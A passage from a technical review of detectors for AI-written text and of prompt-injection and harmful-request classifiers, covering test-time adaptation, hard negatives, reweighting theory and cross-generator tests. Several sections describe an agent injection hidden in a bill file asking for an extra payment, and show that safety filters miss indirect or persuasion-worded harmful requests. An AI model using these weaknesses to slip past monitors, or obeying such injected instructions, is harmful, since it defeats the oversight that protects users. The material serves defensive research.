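Much of the change may be in what people write about. In a separate analysis, Ren and colleagues compared AI-research abstracts from 2020 with sentences from 2025 that their detectors judged very likely to be human. Features describing the subject, such as whether a sentence discussed LLMs' reasoning, distinguished the two years with an AUROC of 0.75. Features describing style reached 0.55, barely better than guessing. The comparison probably understates changes in style, because the detectors had already removed sentences that looked like AI writing. It still suggests that a detector can wrongly flag people for discussing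 new subjects, even if their style has changed little.

### Learning from unlabelled texts

Ren and colleagues' solution is test-time adaptation, which means continuing to train the detector on the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. The method relies on similarities between AI texts, which arise because many people use the same few LLMs. Ren and colleagues cite a *New York Times* story about two professors who asked students to admit to using LLMs without permission. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". One such reply would be weak evidence, but many together suggest that students used an LLM to write the apology.

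Their main method works as follows when the LLM is new but human writing has not changed:

1. Collect texts that are known to be human.
2. Collect an unlabelled batch of recent submissions, some of them written by the new LLM.
3. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the batch, treating the whole batch as AI for now.
4. Estimate how much of the batch is human by comparing how often the two sets get very high "human" scores. If 40% of the known human texts do, and 20% of the batch, then about half the batch is probably human.
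5. Set aside that share of the batch, taking the most human-looking texts. Treat the rest as AI and train again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, then use the resulting classifier.

In the example with M and T, suppose half the batch is human and half is by generator B. T appears in 5% of known human texts but 47.5% of the batch, while M appears in 1% of known human texts and 5.5% of the batch. The builder can see from this that T is the better sign of whatever is new in the batch, without any labelled texts by B.

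However, step 4 would slightly overestimate the human share. About 94% of known human texts have neither feature, compared with 51.5% of the batch, which gives an estimate of 55% instead of 50%. This happens because the method assumes that no AI text gets the most human-looking scores, but 9% of B's texts also have neither feature.

Ren and colleagues prove that the approach can work perfectly if some available classifier separates human text from both old and new AI text without error. Among the classifiers that pass all human text, the one that flags the most texts in the batch must flag all the AI text in it. The proof assumes unlimited data, and that the human texts in the batch are of the same kind as the known ones.

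In the experiments with five LLMs, adapted detectors came close to or beat detectors trained on labelled text from the LLM they were tested on. On the four RAID models, the adapted detectors caught 97% to 99% of AI texts. They also performed well on text generated with prompts written to evade detection. Training one takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers included GPT 5.5 but did not report trying the method on GPT 5.4's abstracts.

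When human writing has changed, the method swaps the roles of the two classes. The builder generates fresh AI text, treats it as the known class and looks for human text in the batch. In the 2010 simulation, this kept the share of human sentences correctly passed almost constant, at 90.2% in 2010 and 89.8% in 2020. But the detector missed more AI text than an ordinary one did. For a version that also used labelled human text from 2010, the share of human sentences correctly passed fell from 91.1% to 85.9%.

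### What adaptation assumes

Adaptation needs a batch of texts, so it is little use to a teacher with one suspicious essay. The AI texts in the batch must also have something in common. Ren and colleagues found that adaptation worked fairly well with several LLMs at once, but it might not if every student used a different LLM and a different tool to disguise the result.

The known human texts must also resemble the human texts the detector will judge. In one RAID experiment, the detector had human scientific abstracts as its known class, and its batch mixed other human abstracts with AI-written news. It caught all the AI news but correctly passed only 14% of human news articles, probably because it had learned to flag news. The ordinary detector correctly passed 13%, so adaptation did not solve the problem of an unfamiliar subject here.

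Ren and colleagues also note that someone could corrupt the training by deliberately submitting misleading texts, and that they did not test what happens when LLMs and human writing change together, as both do in reality.

Adaptation also makes testing harder. The detector changes with each batch, so last month's false-positive rate may not apply to this month's version, and the verdict on one person's essay can depend on what other people submitted. A tester would have to evaluate the whole procedure on a series of batches with known labels. The results would show how well the procedure adapted to past changes, but the next change could be of a different kind.

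### The case for retraining

One reply is that a detector doesn't have to be permanent if its maker updates it quickly. Emi (2024), in *Pangram Text Update*, described a system for taking in large amounts of text from new LLMs as soon as they are public. He also observed that new LLMs were starting to sound alike, which should make it easier to detect each one using examples from the others. The May 2026 update supports the argument for quick updates, but GPT 5.4 counts against relying on similarity between LLMs, at least for scientific abstracts.

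Retraining doesn't help people who used the old version in the meantime. A journal editor who screened abstracts with Pangram in April would have missed many written by GPT 5.4. How much this matters depends on how often such failures happen and how long they last. But Pangram has done well on other new LLMs, such as Llama 4, before training on them.

The company has a stronger reply on human writing. Ren and colleagues estimated how much LLM use had grown in abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary detectors, trained on text from 2020, gave an increase more than three times as large as the adapted detector's. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the adapted detector's, and Ren and colleagues accept that a large, professionally trained detector may be able to cope with the drift in human writing so far.

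*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also finds a wide gap between detectors. Its researchers sampled 20,100 web pages from 30 crawls in a control period, when they expected almost no AI text. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the pages (7.9%), while Pangram 4 flagged two. Poor results from a small detector are therefore weak evidence about a large one. But old web pages can't show how Pangram classifies human writing from 2026, especially by people who have picked up phrases from LLMs.

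### Tests on release day

The disagreement is partly about how often new LLMs defeat existing detectors, which could be measured by testing detectors on the day each LLM is released. Before the release, a tester would publish the prompts, the subjects, the detector's version and threshold, and the recall that would count as a failure. The tester would then generate the texts and run the detector before the detector's maker could train it on the new LLM's output. An older LLM given the same prompts would serve as a control, as it did for Ren and colleagues.

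Existing tests have some of these features. Masrour's test had a stated date and came before any training on GPT 5.4, but Pangram chose the prompts and produced the texts. Some of the prompts dated from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when Pangram reported accuracy above 99.8%. Reusing prompts makes it easier to compare LLMs, but it can't reveal a weakness on subjects that the prompts leave out. Ren and colleagues' test was independent and found such a weakness, but it covered only one prompt and one kind of writing. A better test would be independent, use texts as varied as Pangram's, and report each subject separately so that good results on essays couldn't hide a failure on abstracts.

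The tester would then repeat the test with fresh texts after every update. For each LLM, this would give the detector's recall on release day and the time it took to recover. For GPT 5.4's abstracts, these were 34% and about ten weeks. The recall measures generalisation and the recovery time measures how quickly the company retrains, whereas a single test in June would have mixed the two.

Repeating the test would also catch any new errors that an update introduced. After the 3.3 update, Pangram noticed a slight rise in false positives on human text run through Google Translate, even though its overall false positive rate had fallen.

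Makers change or withdraw old versions of their detectors, which limits when each version can be tested. Epoch AI fixed the versions it tested in June 2026 because companies can update detectors without notice. According to The Decoder, Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until 30 September 2026. After a version is gone, nobody can test it on an LLM that was released while it was in use.

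A hundred texts per subject would reveal a collapse like the one with GPT 5.4, though not a fall from 99.5% to 98%. The number of releases limits the test more. If a detector passed ten release-day tests in a row, and those releases were a random sample of future ones, the chance of failure on the next could still be as high as 26%. Each company has a few major releases a year, so narrowing that range would take a year or more, and the detector's maker would probably have replaced it several times by then. Buyers would learn more from the record about the maker's way of building detectors than about any one version.

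Testing a detector on the day each new generator is released would not measure the drift in human writing, which doesn't happen on a particular date. To measure it, a tester would need to commission new human texts every year, watch people write them, and check how many the detector flags.

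## Whether hard negatives teach the right distinction

A release-day test can show that a detector works on a new LLM, but not whether its hard negatives contributed. Emi and Spero believe that hard negatives teach a detector a difference between human and AI writing that also holds for other texts. A sceptic could reply that they only make the detector less likely to flag texts like the ones it got wrong. Either way, false positives on held-out data would fall. The mathematics of upweighting supports the sceptic. Experiments with matched negatives, which copy a positive in everything except the property that the classifier should detect, give Emi and Spero some support.

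### What a weight does to the score

Suppose that among the training examples that look like a certain input x, a share q are positives. A classifier with enough data and enough freedom will give x a probability of q. The odds that x is a positive are q/(1 − q), and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is the score that many classifiers compute internally. If the builder multiplies the loss on negatives like x by w(x), each of them counts as w(x) negatives. The odds fall to q/(w(x)(1 − q)), so:

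new log-odds = old log-odds − log w(x)

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for probabilities. A weight of 10 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, so an input that would have scored 50% scores 9%, and one that would have scored 99% scores 91%. With a threshold of 50%, the classification changes only for inputs that would have scored between 50% and 91%.

Upweighting every negative equally lowers every score by the same amount, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold and doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Upweighting only the hard negatives changes the ranking because it lowers the scores of inputs that resemble them and barely changes the others. In the earlier example with M and T, a weight of 20 reduced the log-odds of texts with M alone from 2.3 to −0.5, so the classifier stopped flagging them, while texts without M kept almost the same score.

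The formula does not apply to an input unlike anything in the training data, because q is undefined there and no weight can change that. The classifier will still produce a score, which depends on the type of model, its earlier training and how it generalises from its training examples. Text from a new LLM with unfamiliar writing patterns may well be such an input.

Upweighting can still affect such text indirectly. Real classifiers can't set the score of each kind of text separately, so lowering it for one kind also lowers it for others that share some of its features. This could help with unfamiliar human writing, as it may have done with Pangram's emails. It could also make the classifier miss AI text that shares features with the hard negatives, and the mathematics doesn't determine which will happen.

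### Why flexible networks can lose the effect of weights

Weights on training examples matter when a classifier cannot fit every example, because they influence which ones it gets wrong. A large neural network can often fit them all, including the hard negatives, so there are no training errors to trade off.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each. In some runs, they weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on individual test images about as often (82%) as networks that differed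 only in their random seed (78%).

The formula for log-odds helps explain why. When a network classifies an example correctly with a high score s, its loss is roughly e^(−s). Multiplying that loss by 10 gives e^(−(s − 2.3)), so an example with a weight of 10 needs about 2.3 more points of score to reach the same loss. That is a lot when typical scores are around 3, but very little once they have grown to 50. Networks keep increasing their scores long after they have classified every training example correctly, because doing so keeps reducing the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the effect formally. In the simplest case, a linear classifier ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, which depends on the positions of the examples and not on their weights.

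Builders often change the weights during training, for instance by repeatedly raising them for examples the model currently gets wrong. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that, for certain models, this gives the same result in the long run as ordinary unweighted training (ERM). The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model that predicts numbers and has more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, only one total change of this kind makes the model fit every example exactly. The weights therefore affect the steps taken during training but not the final parameters.

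Zhai and colleagues extended the proof to very wide neural networks, where the result holds approximately. They also considered an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so stops scores from growing without limit. The penalty preserves the effect of the weights only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

The proofs assume that training continues indefinitely and that no example's weight shrinks to zero. Builders stop training most text classifiers much earlier. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Builders usually train BERT on a new task for three or four passes, so a prompt filter built this way would still respond to weights on its hard negatives. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) offers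 a theory of this early phase, so far only for one simple type of loss. The same weight of 10 can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how long the builder trains and how strong a penalty they use. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not preserve the effect of the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

Repeating an example is equivalent to giving it more weight, so its effect can fade in the same way. Adding or removing different examples is not equivalent to reweighting. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the larger class, and upweighting the smaller class did not correct this. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes similar findings by other researchers that discarding majority-group examples can reduce errors on a minority group where upweighting the minority fails.

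Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more training data or starting from a better pretrained model. These results count against collecting one set of hard negatives, multiplying their loss by 10 and training until the network fits everything, but not against Emi and Spero's mining loop, which adds new documents and new mirrors instead of increasing the weight of old ones.

### Where reweighting has worked

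Reweighting has worked well when the training data contains a small group of examples on which a shortcut fails. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network trained to predict hair colour can score well overall by relying partly on gender, but it will then misclassify many blond men.

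Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested a method called Group DRO on this problem. The builder labels every training example with its group, such as "blond man", and the method keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on the group that each network handled worst:

| How the network was trained | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
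|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted all the data | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The first row agrees with the theory, since a network that fits everything gains nothing from the weights. When something prevented a perfect fit, Group DRO more than doubled accuracy on the worst group, though with early stopping it also reduced overall accuracy by about three points. The theory is not always a reliable guide, however. On a smaller collection of bird photographs, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even though the network fitted all its training data.

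*Just Train Twice*, by Liu and colleagues, trains one model, then trains a second on data in which the first model's mistakes are repeated. This is closer to what builders do with hard negatives. The method uses the mistakes in place of group labels, so it needs none for training. One of its four test datasets consists of online comments, where ordinarily trained models tend to label harmless comments as toxic if they mention a religion or an ethnic group. Those comments are hard negatives, though the method also gives more weight to positives that the first model missed. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points and overall accuracy fell by 4.2. The improvement was about three quarters of what Group DRO achieves with full group labels.

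To use this method for a detector, the builder must stop training the first model early, since a model that fits all its training data has no mistakes to collect. The builder also needs a validation set with group labels to choose the weight and the stopping point. Liu and colleagues found those labels essential, so someone has to know which groups are at risk.

All these experiments tested groups that were also present in the training data, if only in small numbers. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) cites a finding that retraining only a network's last layer on balanced groups gives results similar to Group DRO. This suggests that the earlier layers learned the useful features during ordinary training, and that rebalancing mainly changed how much weight each feature got. A new LLM's texts have no examples in the training data to upweight.

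### Reweighting and left-out datasets

Fomin tried reweighting the training data for prompt filters and measured the results on datasets left out of training. Giving every dataset the same total weight lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point, a milder version lowered it by 0.5, and balancing the kinds of attack lowered it by 0.8. The best of four other remedies, deleting 22 suspected shortcut features from a classifier built on Gemma, gained 0.7 points. Another remedy trained the classifier alongside a second model that predicted which dataset a prompt came from, and penalised the classifier when the prediction was correct. This gained 0.4 points, but with large swings on individual datasets. For comparison, the gap between cross-validation and left-out datasets was 8.4 points of AUROC on Llama.

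Fomin's weights balanced datasets or kinds of attack. None singled out prompts that the classifier had got wrong, so the experiment doesn't directly test hard negatives. Fomin does give a reason to doubt that *Just Train Twice* would do better. The method relies on the classifier's mistakes on its training data to reveal the shortcut. For example, a filter that passes anything laid out like an Enron email makes no mistakes on the Enron emails in its training data, so mining those emails would find no hard negatives.

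### Matched negatives for prompt injections

New examples might supply the missing information that weights can't. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) built negatives that differ from positives as little as possible, then measured which shortcuts disappeared. They studied injections aimed at agents, LLMs that use tools such as email and banking on a user's behalf. Just before each action, a linear classifier examines the LLM's activations and should flag the moment if the agent has just read an injection. A slower check then examines whatever the classifier flags, so every false positive wastes time.

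The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications (banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking), and were all repeated with six open LLMs. The standard method for building the data takes both classes from conversations that contain an attack. The moment right after the agent reads the injection is a positive, and every other moment is a negative. The two classes therefore differ in more than the injection. Positives tend to come at certain points in the conversation, and they follow longer tool outputs because the injection adds text.

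To measure how much this matters, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that contain no information about what anyone wrote. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as how many messages came before, and three are lengths. On the standard test, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of the classifiers that use activations. In applications left out of training, its AUROC was still 0.91 to 0.96.

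That last result exposes a weakness in the leave-one-source-out test that Fomin recommends. The test reveals a shortcut only if the held-out source lacks it. All four applications come from one benchmark that places injections at predictable moments, so a classifier can use the same shortcut on the held-out application and pass.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with altered versions of the same moment. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that asks for another payment first. The altered versions are:

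- A clean twin, with the same bill and no injection.
- A look-alike, with the same signed block but a harmless notice inside it, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday.
- A harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- A plain-text attack, with the attacker's request but no block around it.

The classifier should flag only the real attack and the plain-text attack. To check the twins, the researchers inserted injections into clean conversations, and 85% to 89% of the results matched the attacked conversation exactly.

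For training, they added clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks, along with the other moments from clean conversations. This came to about 2,000 to 2,500 examples on top of the 17,000 to 24,000 in the standard data. They also switched to a slightly different linear classifier, so they trained that classifier on the standard data too, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of the switch. The table gives the median share flagged across the six LLMs, at the default threshold of 0.5:

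| | Original classifier, standard data | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known applications** | | | |
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| **New applications** | | | |
| Clean twins | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 94% | 81% | 10% |
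| Harmless instructions | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 95% | 89% | 58% |

In known applications, the matched data removed most of the false positives with almost no loss of recall on plain-text attacks. The false positive rate on look-alikes fell from 98% to 11%, almost entirely because of the data, while the switch of classifier accounts for about a third of the fall on clean twins. No training set contained harmless instructions, so the improvement on them shows that the classifier had learned something that applied to another kind of harmless text, although it still flagged a third of them.

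In new applications, false positives stayed low, but recall on plain-text attacks fell from 95% to 58%, partly because the classifier gave everything lower scores. It ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the original classifier did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78), so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. For four of the six LLMs, the agent was also much less likely to obey the attacks that the classifier missed.

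The AUROC for telling real attacks from their clean twins better measures how much the classifier learned about injections. Matched data raised it from 0.92 to 0.98 in known applications, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 on average in new ones. The change in new applications varied widely between LLMs. AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.96 with Gemma-4-31B and from 0.77 to 0.84 with Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with Nemotron-Nano-9B. Matched negatives therefore taught the classifier a better distinction in the applications it trained on, but whether this carried over to new ones depended on the LLM.

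Even the results in known applications may be somewhat inflated. AgentDojo uses one attacker bank account or email address throughout an application, so a classifier could partly rely on recognising it. The new applications don't share those details.

### Each kind of negative removes its own shortcut

Kale and Vishwanath also added each ingredient to the standard data separately. These are the shares flagged in known applications. The first row differs slightly from the previous table because they read all these classifiers from the same layer of the LLM:

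| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Plus as many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Plus clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| Plus plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% |

Clean twins removed most of the false positives caused by position but hardly affected those caused by formatting. Look-alikes did roughly the reverse. A builder who added only clean twins and tested only on clean twins would have seen false positives fall by more than half and might have declared the problem solved, even though the classifier still flagged 89% of harmless messages in the attacker's format.

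The third row shows that matching matters, not just the additional data. Adding an equal number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation reduced false positives on twins by 12 points, while adding the twins themselves reduced them by 35.

A much simpler classifier, which only counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output, had the same problem, and matched data reduced it too. Its false positive rate on look-alikes in known applications fell from 81% to 4%. In new applications, at the default threshold, it flagged no clean twins, look-alikes or harmless instructions, but it also flagged no plain-text attacks. As with Pangram's 2024 results, low false positive rates are hard to interpret without recall.

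### When hard negatives create a new shortcut

Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that hard negatives can make a classifier much worse. The study looked at filters for harmful requests, which tend to react to blunt wording. It used 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. The LLM Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, so a filter is most useful when the wording is indirect.

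Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, an open filter, on 450 of the requests with different sets of harmless prompts, and set each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The hard negatives came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives recall on held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered, false positives on XSTest (250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how do I kill a Python process"), and recall on outside benchmarks where the request uses a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority:

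| Training data | Recall, indirect requests | False positives, XSTest | Recall, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 23.8% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Harmful requests as found, ordinary harmless prompts | 42.2% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 3.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, each in three wordings | 88.9% | 9.4% | 36.1% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91.4% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
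| Three wordings, plus matched negatives and distillation | 87.6% | 4.8% | 23.4% |

Adding OR-Bench to the simplest training set reduced false positives on XSTest by about four points, but recall on indirect requests fell from 42.2% to 3.5%. Karne explains that OR-Bench prompts are worded indirectly, like many disguised attacks, and that the training set contained few harmful prompts in the same style. The filter learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a prompt is harmless. When the training set already contained indirect harmful requests, the filter could still catch similar requests, but recall on persuasion fell from 36.1% to 3.5%.

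The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. As Karne puts it, "a style that appears under one label only becomes a shortcut". A version trained on harmful requests in all three wordings, but harmless prompts only in users' original wording, wrongly flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same three ways cut this to 1.1%.

The last row of the table shows the same principle applied to alarming words. Karne took 450 harmless requests that contain such words and rewrote each in the three wordings. Karne also trained this version with distillation, which here means a penalty for moving the scores of harmless prompts away from the original filter's. Together, the two changes cut false positives on XSTest from 9.4% to 4.8%, but recall on persuasion fell by 13 points.

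The matched negatives account for a little over half of the improvement. When they were used without distillation, the false-positive rate fell from 9.4% to 6.8%, whereas both changes together halved it. XSTest has only 250 prompts, so the drop to 6.8% is about seven prompts and could be chance. The evidence that both changes together help is firmer, because Karne repeated the experiment on another filter, Llama Guard 3, and false positives fell from 29.6% to 13.3%. Average recall on 24 outside benchmarks rose from 44.0% to 47.5% on Llama Guard 3 but fell from 55.3% to 52.4% on Qwen3Guard, so recall often falls, but not always.

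### Control tests

To find out what hard negatives have taught a classifier, a builder can start with a baseline given only metadata. For a prompt filter, the metadata could be Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers. For an AI-text detector, it could be length, number of paragraphs and types of punctuation, which would have caught the mismatched quotation marks that Nakajima and Mizuno had to correct. If the baseline does nearly as well as the classifier, the test can't show that the classifier has learned anything more. The builder then needs a harder test, although the result doesn't prove that the classifier uses the metadata.

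Matched pairs can test whether a classifier has learned the right distinction, but both the injection and its usual formatting should be varied. Removing the injection and keeping its surroundings shows whether the classifier reacts to the surroundings. To check that it still recognises the injection, the builder can keep the injection and remove its usual formatting. A builder who makes only the first comparison will favour classifiers that flag very little. For AI text, a synthetic mirror is a reasonable match for topic and length, but the test mirrors should come from a generator and prompt style that the builder did not use for training. Otherwise the detector may succeed by recognising how the builder makes mirrors.

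The builder should also test look-alikes of kinds the classifier never trained on. Kale and Vishwanath did this by putting harmless notices into two other attack formats, one of which begins with "TODO:". Their classifier had seen these formats only in attacks. In known applications, it flagged 92% of the new look-alikes after training on standard data and 49% after training on matched data, compared with 11% in the format with matched negatives. About half of the improvement therefore carried over to formats without them. A builder who tested only the familiar format would have overestimated how well the classifier ignores formatting.

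None of these tests separates the effect of upweighting hard negatives from the effect of including them. To do that, the builder needs to train several versions of the classifier that differ only in their negatives: one without hard negatives, one with the same number of random negatives instead, one with each hard negative counted once, and one with the extra weight. Every version should have the same length of training, because that changes the effect of a weight, and several random seeds, because small differences could come from the seed. The builder should then compare false positives, recall and AUROC on sources that none of the versions trained on.

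Kale and Vishwanath's data contains a small experiment of this kind. One clean moment often serves as the twin of several attacks, so their standard recipe repeats each twin about four times. They also trained a version in which each twin appears once:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged, known applications | Clean twins flagged, new applications |
|---|---|---|
| No twins | 57% | 39% |
| Each twin once | 30% | 26% |
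| Each twin about four times | 22% | 24% |

Repetition reduced false positives by eight points in known applications but only two in new ones. The AUROC for attacks against their twins was the same to two decimal places with and without repetition. Nearly all of the improvement that carried over to new applications therefore came from including the twins in the training data rather than from the extra weight. The experiment covers one type of classifier and a fairly modest weight, so a larger weight or a fine-tuned network could behave differently.

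## Whether results on known generators predict the next one

A detector's maker can't test it on LLMs that don't exist yet, so they must predict how it will perform on them from its results on existing ones. Pangram's results are mixed evidence on whether this is safe, since it succeeded on seven LLMs absent from its training but failed on GPT 5.4's abstracts. How far a maker can rely on past results depends on how much the detector's performance varies between LLMs and how many LLMs they have tested it on.

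### How to read a cross-generator matrix

To measure the variation, a tester can train a separate detector on each of several generators and test every detector on every generator. Let R(i, j) be the recall, at a fixed false-positive rate, of a detector trained on generator i and tested on texts by generator j. With K generators, this gives a K × K table of results. The diagonal entries, where i = j, show how well each detector handles the generator it was trained on, and the rest show how well it transfers to the others.

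Every generator should receive the same prompts, so that differences between columns come from the generators. The human texts should also stay the same. A detector with a fixed threshold then makes the same false positives in every column, and only its recall can change. If half the test texts are human, a 10-point drop in accuracy between columns means a 20-point drop in recall.

David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, comes close to this design. David gave OpenAI's LLMs the titles of scientific articles, summaries of news stories and prompts for short stories, then trained RoBERTa detectors on the results. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over ten random seeds, with the LLMs in order of release:

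| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

The diagonal is the first thing to check. Here it runs from 96% to 98%, so a detector can learn to recognise text from each of the four LLMs. The low figures elsewhere are therefore failures of transfer. If the diagonal figure for o4-mini had also been 22%, that might have meant its texts were too close to human writing or the training set was too small.

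The matrix is also asymmetric. The detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of o4-mini's texts, while the one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. Lack of data doesn't explain this, because the GPT-3.5 detector had about five times as many examples. David concludes that training on newer LLMs generally transfers better to older ones than the reverse. The OpenAI results fit this conclusion, with an average recall of 77% from newer to older models and 63% from older to newer. But the pattern reverses in David's matrix for four of Anthropic's Claude models, where the average is 68% from newer to older and 72% from older to newer.

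Release dates can't fully explain the OpenAI results either. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in the same month, yet the detector trained on o4-mini caught 96% of GPT-4.1's texts, while the one trained on GPT-4.1 caught only 75% of o4-mini's. One possible explanation, which David did not test, is that GPT-4.1 has a quirk that o4-mini lacks, like the marker M in the earlier example, while both models leave the traces that the o4-mini detector learned.

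Average recall off the diagonal is 70%, but the lowest is 22%. A detector's maker facing an unknown LLM needs to know both figures. Only the results above the diagonal are relevant to the maker, because there the detector was trained on an older LLM than the one it was tested on. Recall there ranges from 22% to 92%. For LLMs next to each other in the table, it is 75% to 92%, which supports the case for retraining after every release.

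Each of these detectors, like Ren and colleagues' small ones, learned from only one LLM, so the matrix can't be used to predict how a commercial detector will do. It also doesn't measure the effect of hard negatives. David built another detector by mining and repeating human texts that looked like AI writing, but tested it only on LLMs from its training data and used the plain detector for the matrices. Comparing a matrix with mining to one without would show whether mining improves transfer.

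### Changing one thing at a time

When a test combines a new LLM with new prompts and new subject matter, the tester can't tell which change caused a fall in recall. Xia and colleagues therefore changed only the prompt in one set of tests, only the LLM in another, and only the dataset in a third. Accuracy was nearly perfect when none of the three changed.

Most changes of prompt made little difference, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training texts or only the test texts came from a prompt that included three human texts as examples. The test sets were half human, so an accuracy of 80% would mean a recall of only 60% if the detector made no false positives.

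When only the LLM changed, detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama, while results for other pairs were more stable. Changing the dataset hurt performance the most. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles, although those trained on reviews or on questions and answers transferred better to news. Because the human texts changed along with the dataset, the 57% figure could reflect false positives, missed AI texts or both.

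The design can miss failures that a new LLM and a new prompt cause only in combination. Xia and colleagues compared LLMs using only the plainest prompt, which gives the title and length of the text to write. A detector might catch the texts a new LLM writes from that prompt but miss those the LLM writes after seeing three human examples. The GPT 5.4 episode suggests that such combinations matter, since the change of LLM affected results on scientific abstracts far more than on Pangram's own test texts.

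Xia and colleagues also tested whether 80 features of the writing, such as the share of verbs in the past tense, could explain the failures. They compared how much each feature shifted between training and test texts with the detector's accuracy. When the LLM changed, the past tense had the strongest correlation for one type of detector, at 0.42, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For another type of detector, trained on the same texts, the best predictor was the frequency of the pronoun "it". When the dataset changed, no feature remained significant after they corrected for the number of features tested. A detector's maker therefore can't predict how it will do on a new LLM by checking one or two features of the LLM's prose.

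### Three results that seem to conflict

Three studies from spring 2026 tested detectors on generators outside their training data and got very different results. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on human and ChatGPT answers to questions in the HC3 dataset. They then tested the detectors on answers to HC3 questions from five open LLMs with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on these LLMs, close to its 0.999 on ChatGPT.

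On a second dataset, ELI5, the RoBERTa detector's AUROC fell to 0.858 on the smallest Qwen model, and a DeBERTa detector scored between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever LLM had written the answers. DeBERTa failed mostly because it took most of the human answers for AI writing, giving them an average score of 0.85 out of 1. A tester who saw only the low AUROC might have blamed the new LLMs.

Baidya and colleagues describe this as a change of domain, but ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which also supplied more than two thirds of their HC3 questions. Differences in collection and cleaning may therefore matter more than differences in subject.

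Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, took detectors trained on two competition datasets, PAN and COLING, and tested them on three LLMs released after both datasets were complete. The detectors use 30 measurable features of a text, such as its number of paragraphs. These are the shares of AI texts they missed:

| LLM | Texts | Missed after training on PAN | Missed after training on COLING |
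|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

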